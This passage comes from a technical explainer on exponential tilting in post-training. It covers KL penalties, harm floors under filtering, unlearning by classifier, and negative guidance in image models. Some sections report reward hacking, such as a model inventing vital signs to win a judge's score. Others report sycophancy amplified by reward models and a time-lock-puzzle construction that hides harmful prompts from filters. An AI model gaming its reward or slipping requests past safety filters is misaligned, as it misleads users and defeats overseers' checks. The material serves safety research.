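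Conditioning achieves 99.4% of the possible improvement over the base model. By the identity in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, the shortfall of about 0.00009 equals β times the KL divergence from the conditioned distribution to the tilted distribution.

The tilt still keeps some of B because of how the penalty behaves close to zero. Write p for p(B|x), let b be the new probability of B, and leave the proportions within B and outside it unchanged. Then

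J(b) = −bΔ − β [ b log(b/p) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − p)) ],

and its derivative is

−Δ − β log( [b/(1 − b)] / [p/(1 − p)] ).

As b approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the derivative goes to plus infinity. So if a model never produces B, allowing a tiny amount of it increases J for any finite gap. J stops increasing where the derivative is zero, and solving for that point gives the odds formula again. Exact zero is optimal only if the gap is infinite, meaning every reply in B scores minus infinity. With a fixed gap, lowering β brings the tilt arbitrarily close to conditioning, a limit Kruszewski and colleagues prove for pass/fail rewards.

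All of this depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. With the base model first, the divergence to the conditioned model is infinite, as in the poem example. A penalty in that direction would therefore rule out exact removal, and it would also leave much more of B at any given β. The quantity to maximize would be

−bΔ − β [ p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ],

which has its maximum where p/b − (1 − p)/(1 − b) = Δ/β. With p = 0.01, Δ = 2 and β = 0.1, the solution is b ≈ 0.00048. That is 480,000 events in a billion uses, about 23 million times as many as with the usual penalty. Lowering β would also help far less, because b would fall roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially.

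### Training a model toward conditioning

Since the conditioned distribution is so close to the base model, a developer can train toward it directly, without a score. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) do this in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, where they call the conditioned distribution a minimal targeted update.

The method was developed because older ways of training on bad examples specify only what should become less likely. One such loss lowers the log-probability of flagged words, and another, called unlikelihood, raises the log-probability of avoiding them. Neither specifies where the freed probability should go, so a model that repeats a single harmless word can do as well on both losses as one that keeps all its harmless variety.

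Targeted negative training starts by generating replies with the original model and marking the unwanted spans. At each marked token, the target is the original model's next-token distribution with that token's probability set to zero and the rest rescaled. At every other position, the target is the original distribution. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token in a single pass, so the trainer can calculate the divergence from each target exactly, without sampling. Developers can also add more bad tokens later, in any order, because removing one token and rescaling doesn't interfere with doing the same to another.

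The target edits each token separately, so it matches the conditioned distribution for each next token but not always for whole replies. In the earlier example with "quite bad" and "rather bad", the target would leave "quite" and "rather" at 0.5 each, as a mask does.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they had trained to reply to online comments. An automatic classifier flagged 8.2% of the original model's replies as toxic. The researchers then compared methods at settings that cut this rate by at least three quarters.

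| | Original | Unlikelihood | Best targeted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with toxic language | 8.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Replies identical to the original model's | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Stray "??" in the output | 4 | 1,122 | 3 |

The targeted variant removed more of the unwanted behavior and changed other behavior less. But 1% of the replies were still toxic, even though its target gave the flagged tokens essentially no probability. The training data covers only some of the contexts in which a toxic word can appear, and the network has to generalize to the others. Zhang and colleagues warn that training could even make similar bad words more common if nobody flagged them.

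To get the 1% figure, the researchers always had the model choose its most likely next token, so each prompt produced exactly one reply. A prompt could count as clean even if it had a large chance of a toxic reply under random sampling, so the figure also isn't the residual probability in the odds formula.

Factual errors were harder to remove. According to an automatic check, the original summarization model invented something in about 21% of its summaries. One targeted variant reduced this to 3.7%. The older loss on log-probabilities reduced it to 3.1% but raised the number of word repetitions from 76 to 1,297. On a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2, the targeted methods had the better trade-off for reductions of up to half, but larger reductions were difficult to achieve with them.

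The order of the distributions matters here too. Let c be the conditioned distribution and q the model in training. KL(q‖c) is infinite if q gives B any probability at all, whereas KL(c‖q) can be small even if B remains. With p(B|x) = 1%, KL(c‖q) is only 0.0101 nats for the untouched base model, so removing the last traces of B reduces it very little. Zhang and colleagues' best variant on toxicity used KL(c‖q) except at the flagged tokens, where it used KL(q‖c) after adding 10⁻⁶ to every target probability to keep the divergence finite.

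Kruszewski and colleagues note that, for whole replies, KL(q‖c) only weakly penalizes the loss of acceptable replies, so models tend to settle on a few safe outputs, as in Dymetman's toy model. Their own method mixes KL(q‖c) and KL(c‖q) in an adjustable proportion. They tested it on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and treated incorrect proofs as B. Settings near KL(q‖c) gave the highest success rate on a single attempt, but settings near KL(c‖q) solved the most problems when the model had 256 attempts, because the model kept a wider range of correct proofs.

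### Whether filters leave a floor

An output filter can in principle remove the unwanted behavior that remains after a tilt. Dutt and colleagues argue that in practice it can't, and that every aligned model has a "harm floor", a positive rate of harmful output that persists as the filter becomes stronger. They start from their theorem that reweighting preserves support. The odds formula also gives how much of B survives, from a large share of all replies to 10⁻¹¹ or less.

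The filter can be any procedure that queries the model at most q times per prompt and then selects an output. The paper states that for each q, there is a positive constant that no such filter can push the harmful rate below.

They also measured how often replies were harmful in practice, using cybersecurity prompts and a public set of unsafe requests. One of their filters drew q replies from the model and returned the one with the lowest risk score, based on a list of keywords. For two of the models, these shares of the returned replies counted as harmful:

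| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The rates fall quickly at first, then hardly at all. Other filters produced the same pattern, including one in which the model also criticized its own output.

However, the claimed lower bound fails for a filter that is allowed to refuse every prompt. Such a filter can return a fixed refusal without querying the model, so its harmful rate is zero. It would be useless, but the bound doesn't require the filter to be useful. The bound can hold only if the filter must return one of the model's own replies, as the filters in the experiments had to.

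Even under that rule, a perfect detector would do much better than the measured filters. It would pick an acceptable reply whenever one was available, so it would fail only when all q replies were in B. Its harmful rate would be the average of p(B|x)^q over prompts. This is above zero for every finite q, so the formal statement is true, but it approaches zero as q grows unless there are prompts for which the model never gives an acceptable reply. If every prompt had the same 42% chance of a harmful reply from Llama, the rate at q = 16 would be about one in a million. If the filter could refuse when all q replies were bad, its harmful rate would be exactly zero, and the average of p(B|x)^q would instead be its refusal rate.

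A plateau could appear even with a perfect detector, because some prompts draw harmful replies more often than others. The Llama figures would fit a set of prompts in which 29% draw a harmful reply 99.85% of the time and the other 71% do so 19% of the time. The first group would then account for nearly all failures at q = 16 and q = 64, but the failure rate would keep falling slowly, to about 6% at q = 1,000. The fit is weak evidence that the prompts actually split this way, since three adjustable numbers can always be fitted to three measurements, but it shows that 64 samples are too few to establish a limit.

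A simpler explanation is that the detector was poor. The filter looked for risky keywords, and the test for harm also matched fixed patterns, such as exploit terminology, step-by-step instructions and refusal phrases. If the two sets of rules classify a reply differently, drawing more samples won't fix that. Dutt and colleagues report that the replies that got through typically presented harmful content as education or analysis, or gave usable help alongside a disclaimer. Some of these may be real failures, while others may be ordinary explanations that the harm test flagged for their vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that they used no human ratings and that their rates are not definitive lower bounds.

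Their other theorems don't establish a lasting lower bound on the unwanted behavior's probability either. One gives a lower bound proportional to d/m for filters that can query only averages over the model's behavior, where m is the number of queries and d measures how complicated the rule separating harmful from harmless can be. For a fixed d, this bound goes to zero as m increases. Another theorem shows that if the filter can't detect a harmful feature, the filtered distribution must stay some distance from the conditioned one. This distance doesn't imply that harm remains, because a filter that always refuses also produces a distribution far from the conditioned one, yet it produces no harm.

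### When no filter can recognize the behavior

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument about filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They require a prompt filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out the trivial solution of rejecting every prompt. They then prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. If such a filter accepts 99% of the innocent prompts, it must also accept close to 99% of these harmful ones.

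The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, long computation to solve, even on many machines at once. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker's program replaces those bits with an encrypted request and a puzzle containing the key to that request. Both look random until the puzzle is solved, so a filter without enough time to solve it can't distinguish the resulting prompts from innocent ones. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

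The argument assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a developer with an equally capable and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. They also prove versions of the argument that apply to any filter running in polynomial time, the usual definition of an efficient program, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish a key of its own. Filters that rewrite prompts face a similar barrier if the model's developer can watermark text in a way that survives the rewriting.

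For output filters, the construction hides the harm in the reply. Ball and colleagues start with any model and build a second one, together with a definition of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even for filters with more computing time than the model. B and the conditioned distribution are still well defined, but nobody can carry out the rejection sampling that would produce that distribution. Kim and colleagues found a different obstacle, since their constraint was easy to check but it was difficult to generate replies token by token that satisfied it.

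These results are about what can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. They respond that flaws which once seemed artificial have later caused serious damage, citing the 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which a supposedly theoretical weakness led to the theft of more than $60 million. That example is a reason for caution about filters in general, but it can't be used to estimate how often filters for current models will fail. The result about output filters also doesn't apply to behaviors that are easy to recognize, because, as Ball and colleagues point out, output filters for those are trivial to build.

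## What happens when the score is wrong

The previous section's figure of two unwanted replies in 100 billion, for a score gap of 2 and β = 0.1, holds only if the score is correct. In practice, scores come from classifiers, reward models and language models acting as judges, all of which misjudge some replies. These mistakes usually leave far more of B than full support does.

### The missed-output floor

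As before, let the base model produce B with probability p = 1%, and let acceptable replies score 0. Now suppose the score catches only 95% of B, measured by base probability, and gives those replies −2. The remaining share, m = 5%, scores 0, like good output. These missed replies and the acceptable ones both have a weight of 1 at every strength, so the tilt never changes the odds between them. As β approaches zero, the caught replies disappear and the residual probability approaches

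p m / (p m + 1 − p) = 0.0005 / 0.9905 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one reply in 2,000. Added strength can't lower this floor, and if the missed replies score higher than good ones, added strength raises their probability. The table compares the residual probability of B in three invented cases.

| β | Score correct | 5% of B scores the same as good output | 5% of B scores 0.5 above good output |
|---|---|---|---|
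| Base model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.5 | 1.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.070 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.92 |

At β = 0.1, the missed replies leave about 24 million times as much of B as full support alone would. In the last column, the missed replies have a weight of exp(0.5/β), which is 148 at β = 0.1. This raises their total from 0.0005 to 0.074. Dividing by the new sum of 1.064 gives an unwanted-reply rate of 7%, seven times the base model's rate. The residual probability in this column is lowest, at 0.15%, when β is about 0.58. When β is below about 0.17, the tilted model produces more unwanted replies than the base model.

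A filter that makes the same mistakes as the score doesn't help. It rejects the replies the tilt has already suppressed and passes the missed ones, so it also leaves one unwanted reply in 2,000. Reaching one in a billion would require m to be about 10⁻⁷, which means the score could miss only one unwanted reply in ten million.

The floor is exactly flat only if all acceptable replies have the same score. If their scores vary, a strong enough tilt moves nearly all the probability to the few replies that score highest. If those replies are acceptable, B disappears, along with most of the variety in the output, but if they are unwanted, B appears in almost every reply.

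*How to post-train on a surrogate*, which the earlier derivation of the tilt drew on, contains a version of this calculation. It assumes there is one good output and K unwanted ones. A judge overrates all the unwanted outputs by the same margin, and experts have corrected the judge on some of them. The uncorrected outputs keep their inflated weight after training. When the margin is zero and the strength is unlimited, the paper's formula reduces to the floor above, where m is the uncorrected share.

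Checking the score on ordinary outputs is unlikely to reveal the problem. In the example, one in 2,000 of the base model's outputs is a missed reply, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none.

### When preference training amplifies a behavior

Shapira and colleagues give a general condition for a tilt to make a behavior more common. Let g(y) be any numerical measure of the behavior. The tilt changes its average by

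Cov( g(y), exp(r(x,y)/β) ) / Z(x),

where the covariance is taken under the base model. If g is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, this is the difference formula from the previous section, and B becomes more common exactly when its average weight u exceeds the average weight v of acceptable replies. Best-of-n selection obeys the same rule, with a power of the reply's percentile rank in place of the exponential.

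For a weak tilt, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so only average scores matter, and B grows if unwanted replies score higher on average than acceptable ones. For a strong tilt, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. In the last column of the table, unwanted replies score 1.875 lower on average than acceptable ones, so a weak tilt suppresses B. At β = 0.1, the few overrated unwanted replies dominate u, and B grows instead. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few acceptable replies with very high scores turn amplification under a weak tilt into suppression under a strong one.

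They apply the condition to sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Reward models learn from people's choices between replies, so people's preference for agreement can carry over into the score. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply.

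This average can be negative even if agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% beat it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the replies that almost always lose pull the average log-odds down to 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 ≈ −0.09.

To find out how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three model sizes.

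When best-of-n was applied to a separate model, increasing n made agreement with the user more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' errors more often than it had before the training.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two instructions may have produced replies that differ in tone as well as content, and a reward model might simply give higher scores to an encouraging tone. The reward models were also small by current standards.

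Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents amplification. Whenever u exceeds v, the developer subtracts β log(u/v) from the score of every agreeing reply. For B in the last column of the table, at β = 0.1, u ≈ 7.4 and v = 1, so the penalty is 0.2 and B falls from 7% back to 1%. The correction restores the base model's rate but does not reduce it further. It also requires a detector for agreement, and any agreeing reply the detector misses keeps its original score.

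### Errors with heavy tails

In the table, the score overrates some replies by a fixed amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with no upper limit. It defines the score as U = V + X, where V is a reply's true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Stock market returns are a common example.

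If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model can be built by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of scores above t to c/t, without changing the relative odds among replies on either side of t. The average score rises by at least about c, since a fraction c/t of the replies now scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P(U > t)), where U is the base model's score. It goes to zero as t increases because, with a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

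For example, suppose the chance of exceeding t is t⁻³, and take c = 10.

- With t = 1,000, the new model produces an extreme reply 1% of the time. Its average score rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats.
- With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 replies. The average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases, and choosing a higher t would not reduce it.

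The derivation of the tilt also fails when the score is heavy-tailed. The normalizer Z(x), which is the base model's average of exp(r/β), is then infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic because the measured reward rises sharply while the true value barely changes. The probability of B barely changes either. With t = 1,000,000, every reply that scores below t keeps 99.999% of its base probability, so a behavior with a 1% rate would remain at about 1% even though the training curve showed a high reward.

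The theorem shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence, which could also improve the true value. They consider the bad outcome more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target, as some do.

They also prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper bound, then the true value of the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is essential, even when the error averages zero for every true value. In one of their examples, the error varies widely only for mediocre replies, so harder selection mostly picks mediocre replies with large positive errors, and the true value levels off.

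In tests of two open reward models, Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails. The scores of 16,000 replies written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so the construction above doesn't work on that reward model, though the search covered only a tiny part of the space. Bounded scores are another reason to doubt that heavy tails explain most failures. A model with a limited reply length has finitely many possible replies, so its scores are always bounded, and a classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 is bounded by design. The missed-output floor applies to any score that misses some of B, including a bounded one.

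### Choosing which outputs to label

The obvious remedy is to have experts label some outputs and use those labels to correct the score before training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* is about which outputs they should label. If experts label outputs sampled from the base model, they will rarely see the ones the score overrates, because those are rare until training makes them common.

The paper bounds how far the trained model's J falls below the best possible J. The bound is 1/(2β) times the product of two factors. The first is the variance of the score's remaining error on the kind of outputs the experts labeled. The second is a measure of coverage. It is the probability that a trained model gives an output divided by the probability that experts see that output, at its largest over all outputs and all plausible trained models.

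Envelope sampling minimizes the worst case of the coverage factor. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any plausible score could lead to after training, then rescales these values so that they sum to one. If the true score is within M of the judge's score everywhere, and the judge-trained model gives an output probability t, the value before rescaling is

t / ( t + (1 − t) exp(−2M/β) ).

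With M = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an output with t = 0.001 gets a value of 0.957, almost as high as one with t = 0.5, so experts would see both about equally often. In practice, a developer can train a model on the uncorrected judge, sample outputs from it, and keep rare ones more often than common ones.

In the paper's simplified setting with K unwanted outputs, envelope sampling needs on the order of K log K labels to find them all, and no other sampling method does fundamentally better. Sampling from the base model needs about 1/p times as many labels, where p is the total base probability of the unwanted outputs.

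The first experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so Qwen3-4B could score higher by inventing them. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for expert physicians. The researchers labeled eight notes, had another model revise the judge's rubric based on those labels, and then trained Qwen3-4B with DPO using the revised judge.

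| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels from base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The second experiment computed the tilt exactly. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, choosing only between that answer and the correct one. Before tilting, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting toward a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, with β = 0.25, raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting every possible label took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

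Both experiments show that the choice of outputs to label can matter more than the number of labels. They are weaker evidence that a developer could reduce m to nearly zero. The trivia task had only 116 possible answers to label, so researchers could correct the judge one answer at a time. Open-ended text has far too many unwanted outputs to label individually, so the corrected judge has to generalize from its examples, as the revised rubric did for vital signs.

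The method also assumes that the true score lies within a known distance of the judge's, which the researchers acknowledge usually can't be verified. If the judge overrates all the rare bad outputs by similar amounts, the simpler approach of labeling samples from the judge-trained model works as well. The envelope works better when the amounts differ, or when the judge underrates good outputs that training then makes rare.

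### Unlearning with a classifier

Unlearning needs a different kind of score, because the goal is usually to match a retain-only model. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, describe the base model as a mixture,

p(z) = (1 − γ) p_r(z) + γ p_f(z),

where p_r is the distribution of the data to keep, p_f is that of the data to forget, and γ is the share to forget. The target is p_r. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output z came from the retained data is

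f*(z) = (1 − γ) p_r(z) / p(z).

A developer can train a classifier f to distinguish retained samples from forgotten ones. Its ideal output, f*, is proportional to the density ratio p_r/p, where p is the pretrained model's distribution and p_r is the distribution of the retained data, so multiplying p by f* and rescaling gives p_r exactly. Reweighting by the trained classifier is an exponential tilt with score log f and strength 1. Where only the forgotten data has any probability, a perfect classifier would output zero and remove that data completely, but a trained one outputs a small positive number, so some of that data's probability remains.

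Block and colleagues measure the resulting distribution q in two ways. The retain error is KL(p_r‖q), which shows how well q reproduces the retained data. Like KL(c‖q) in the previous section, it can be small even when q still contains forgotten items. The forget error is the average of |p_r(z) − q(z)| over samples from the forgotten data. Both depend on the classifier's excess risk δ, the amount by which its cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible value:

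- The retain error is at most δ/(1 − γ).
- The forget error is at most P √(2δ/(1 − γ)), where P is the highest value of p_f.

If the model has memorized something precisely, p_f is a tall, narrow spike, so P is very large and the second bound guarantees little even for a good classifier.

Block and colleagues show that the dependence on P is real by constructing a classifier that outputs 1 on all retained data and a small constant ε on all forgotten data. Its excess risk is −γ log(1 − ε), which is only about 0.0005 nats when γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. The tilted model still gives the forgotten data a total probability of γε/(1 − γ + γε) ≈ 0.0005, or about one in 2,000, the same as when a classifier misses 5% of the forgotten items entirely.

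In this construction, the sharpness of the spike doesn't change the total leak, but it does determine how widely the leaked probability is spread. If the forgotten data is a single phone number, that number gets the whole leak, whereas each of a thousand equally likely passages would get a thousandth of it. The forget error accounts for this by multiplying the total leak by P. For continuous data, which the theory covers, P can grow without limit. For text, individual outputs have probabilities, so P can't exceed 1 and the bound is less alarming for language models than it first appears.

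### What tempering changes and costs

Block and colleagues' method flattens the base model before tilting it:

q(z) ∝ p(z)^(1/T) f(z),

where T is a temperature of at least 1. In a language model, this happens separately for each next token. Suppose the model has memorized a fact and gives the next token in it a probability of 0.99, with ten alternatives at 0.001 each. The classifier gives the memorized token a weight of 0.05 and the alternatives a weight of 1.

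Without tempering, the memorized token still has a probability of 0.0495/(0.0495 + 0.01) ≈ 83%, because a twentyfold penalty has little effect on a token that starts out 990 times as likely as each alternative. Tempering with T = 2.5 reduces this ratio to about 16, and the memorized token's probability drops to 7%.

Tempering also lowers the probability of correct answers about facts the model should keep. If such a fact has the same token probabilities and the classifier gives every token a weight of 1, the correct token's probability drops from 99% to 61%. That token is still the most likely, so always picking the most likely token gives the same answer as before, but sampling from the probabilities produces many more mistakes.

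The theory describes the same trade-off. Tempering replaces P in the forget bound with P^(1/T), but the bound then shrinks more slowly as the classifier improves. The bound also gains a term that measures the distortion from flattening, which is zero if the retained and forgotten data don't overlap. The retain bound gains a distortion term too.

In a test with one-dimensional bell curves, raising T from 1 to 3 steadily reduced the forget error for an extremely narrow forgotten distribution. For a moderately narrow one, the error fell and then rose, and for a wide one, T = 1 was best. The retain error grew with T in every case. More training data reduced the need for tempering, and with 400 samples, T = 1 was best even for the moderately narrow distribution.

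Block and colleagues tested language models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They started from a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters that had learned about all 200, and tried to make it forget 5% or 10% of them. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model, based on the probability each assigns to wrong answers relative to the right one. A value near zero means the two models clearly differ. Answer quality measures how closely generated answers match the correct ones for questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts.

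| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Answer quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Answer quality, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.000 | 0.948 |
| SimNPO (fine-tuning) | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.536 | 0.840 |
| ULD (tilt with a second model) | 0.169 | 0.944 | 0.012 | 0.944 |
| Classifier tilt, T = 1 | 0.000 | 0.936 | 0.000 | 0.942 |
| Classifier tilt, T = 2.5 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.899 |

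Without tempering, the classifier tilt failed the test completely. Forget quality peaked at T = 2.5 and fell to 0.458 and 0.576 at T = 3. As predicted, the average length-adjusted probability of the correct answer on retained authors also dropped, from 0.991 to 0.415 in the 5% task. The match between generated and correct answers barely changed, from 0.995 to 0.983, but the researchers always generated the most likely token, which hides most of this loss.

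The method takes little compute. Its classifier has 2.65 million parameters, 0.03% as many as the language model, and trains in about five seconds once the model's internal states have been stored. SimNPO took 456 seconds on the same task.

A forget quality of 0.914 means the test found no clear difference from a retain-only model, which is weaker than showing that the two are the same. Some of the improvement may also come from tempering alone. Tempering tends to bring the probabilities of right and wrong answers closer together whatever the classifier outputs, and the test compares those probabilities. A run with tempering but no classifier would separate the two effects. The researchers also chose T by its forget quality on two of the five random seeds they later averaged.

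Another option is to sharpen the classifier by raising f to a power w above 1, which strengthens the tilt. Block and colleagues object that P still multiplies whatever classifier error remains. But in their worst case, squaring the classifier's output would cut the leak from one in 2,000 to about one in 40,000. ULD's results are better evidence for tempering, because the strength of ULD's tilt is adjustable and the researchers tried strengths from 0.5 to 2 without getting close to the tempered method. Sharpening also doesn't help with a forgotten item if the classifier gives it a weight near 1.

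Tempering does reduce such an item's probability if the model has memorized it strongly, because flattening doesn't depend on the classifier. For the same reason, tempering is unsuitable for a behavior that is already rare. In the poem example from the first section, tempering with T = 2.5 raises the probability of an insult from 5% to 19%. The tilt with λ = 3 then lowers it to 1.2%, compared with 0.26% for the same tilt without tempering.

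## How guidance erases a concept from an image model

Block and colleagues had to train a classifier to reweight a language model's outputs. A text-to-image model doesn't need one, because comparing its predictions with and without a concept in the prompt shows how well an image fits the concept. Guidance uses this comparison during generation. The intended reweighting also affects images that never showed the concept, and ordinary guided sampling doesn't achieve that reweighting.

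### Noise, scores and guidance

In papers on image models, x stands for the image rather than the prompt, and c for a concept. A diffusion model learns from noisy copies of real images. A copy at signal level a is

a x₀ + √(1 − a²) ε,

where x₀ is the clean image written as a list of numbers, ε is random noise with variance 1, and a lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (no noise). The network sees the copy and learns to predict ε. To generate a picture, a sampler raises a from 0 to 1 step by step, each time removing some of the predicted noise.

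Multiplying the predicted noise by −1/√(1 − a²) gives the gradient of the log density of noisy images at that noise level. Researchers call this gradient the score, but it differs from the score r that defines a tilt, so "diffusion score" below means the gradient. The diffusion score points toward more probable images. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, the diffusion score at x is μ − x, which points back toward the mean. Multiplying two densities adds their diffusion scores, and constants such as Z(x) drop out because their gradient is zero.

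Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2021, relies on a network that can work with a prompt or with an empty one. The two predictions give diffusion scores s(x|c) and s(x). By Bayes' rule, p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x)/p(c), so the difference s(x|c) − s(x) is the gradient of log p(c|x). The sampler follows

s(x) + w [ s(x|c) − s(x) ].

With w = 1, this is the ordinary model for prompt c. Users typically set w higher, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but less varied. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, they often set it to 7.5.

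### Dividing by the concept's probability

To steer away from a concept, the sampler reverses the sign and follows s(x) − η [ s(x|c) − s(x) ]. This is the gradient of log p(x) − η log p(c|x), so the corresponding distribution is proportional to

p(x) / p(c|x)^η.

That is an exponential tilt of the base model with score r = −log p(c|x) and strength η. An image that certainly shows the concept has p(c|x) = 1, so its weight is 1. Every other image has a larger weight, so images of the concept lose probability only when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

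Unlike the replies in the poem example, acceptable images don't all have the same score. If one image has p(c|x) = 0.001 and another has 0.000001, neither shows the concept for practical purposes, but at η = 1 the second gets a thousand times the weight of the first.

In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) argue for a different target, true exclusion, which is proportional to p(x) (1 − p(c|x)). It gives those two images nearly equal weights, 0.999 and 0.999999, and gives zero weight to an image that certainly shows the concept. If p(c|x) is always 0 or 1, exclusion is the same as conditioning.

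### An example with two modes

Koulischer and colleagues test the two targets on one-dimensional mixtures of bell curves. The figures below are original calculations for an especially simple mixture.

Let each image be a single number. Half of the base model's images come from a normal density L centered on −2, and half from a normal density R centered on +2, both with variance 1. The concept is the right-hand mode. Then p(x) = (L + R)/2 and p(c|x) = R/(L + R) = 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). At η = 1, the target is proportional to

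(L + R)² / (2R) = ½ ( L²/R + 2L + R ).

The exponent of L²/R is −(x + 2)² + (x − 2)²/2 = −(x + 6)²/2 + 16. So L²/R is exp(16) ≈ 8.9 million times a normal density centered on −6.

| Distribution | Share centered on +2 (the concept) | Share centered on −2 | Share centered on −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| p(x)/p(c\|x) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9999997 |
| p(x)(1 − p(c\|x)) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

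The concept's component keeps about one part in 9 million. But nearly all the remaining probability has moved from −2 to −6. Only 0.07% of the base model's images lie below −5, compared with 84% of the target's. The target's KL divergence from the base model is about 8.7 nats, versus 0.63 for exclusion.

The images move left because −log p(c|x) is close to −4x on the left side, so it keeps rising as x falls. Each unit of η shifts the surviving images another 4 to the left, so η = 2 centers them on −10.

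Koulischer and colleagues warn that the target's normalizer can be infinite, in which case the target does not exist. A small change to the example causes this. If the concept's mode has a variance of ½ or less while the other keeps a variance of 1, then at η = 1 the weight 1/p(c|x) grows faster than the base density shrinks, and the normalizer is infinite, as it was for heavy-tailed rewards.

Exclusion leaves the left-hand mode, L, unchanged. Because the two modes overlap, 2.3% of L lies to the right of zero, so about one sample in 44 still falls there. These images resemble the concept but don't come from its mode. A developer might still count them as unwanted, so exclusion separates wanted from unwanted images only as well as p(c|x) does.

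### Why guided sampling misses the tilt

The sampler needs a diffusion score at every noise level, and negative guidance computes each one by combining the two scores available at that level. At signal level a, the result is the score of pₐ(x)/pₐ(c|x)^η, where pₐ is the distribution of noisy images. To sample the tilt of clean images, the sampler would need the score of a noisy version of that tilt, which is a different distribution.

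The correct density at level a is pₐ(x) multiplied by the average of p(c|x₀)^(−η) over the clean images x₀ that could have produced the noisy image x. Guidance instead averages p(c|x₀) first and then raises the result to the power −η. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to come from a clean image with p(c|x₀) = 0.9 and one with p(c|x₀) = 0.001. At η = 1, the correct factor is (1/0.9 + 1/0.001)/2 ≈ 501, but guidance uses 1/0.4505 ≈ 2.2.

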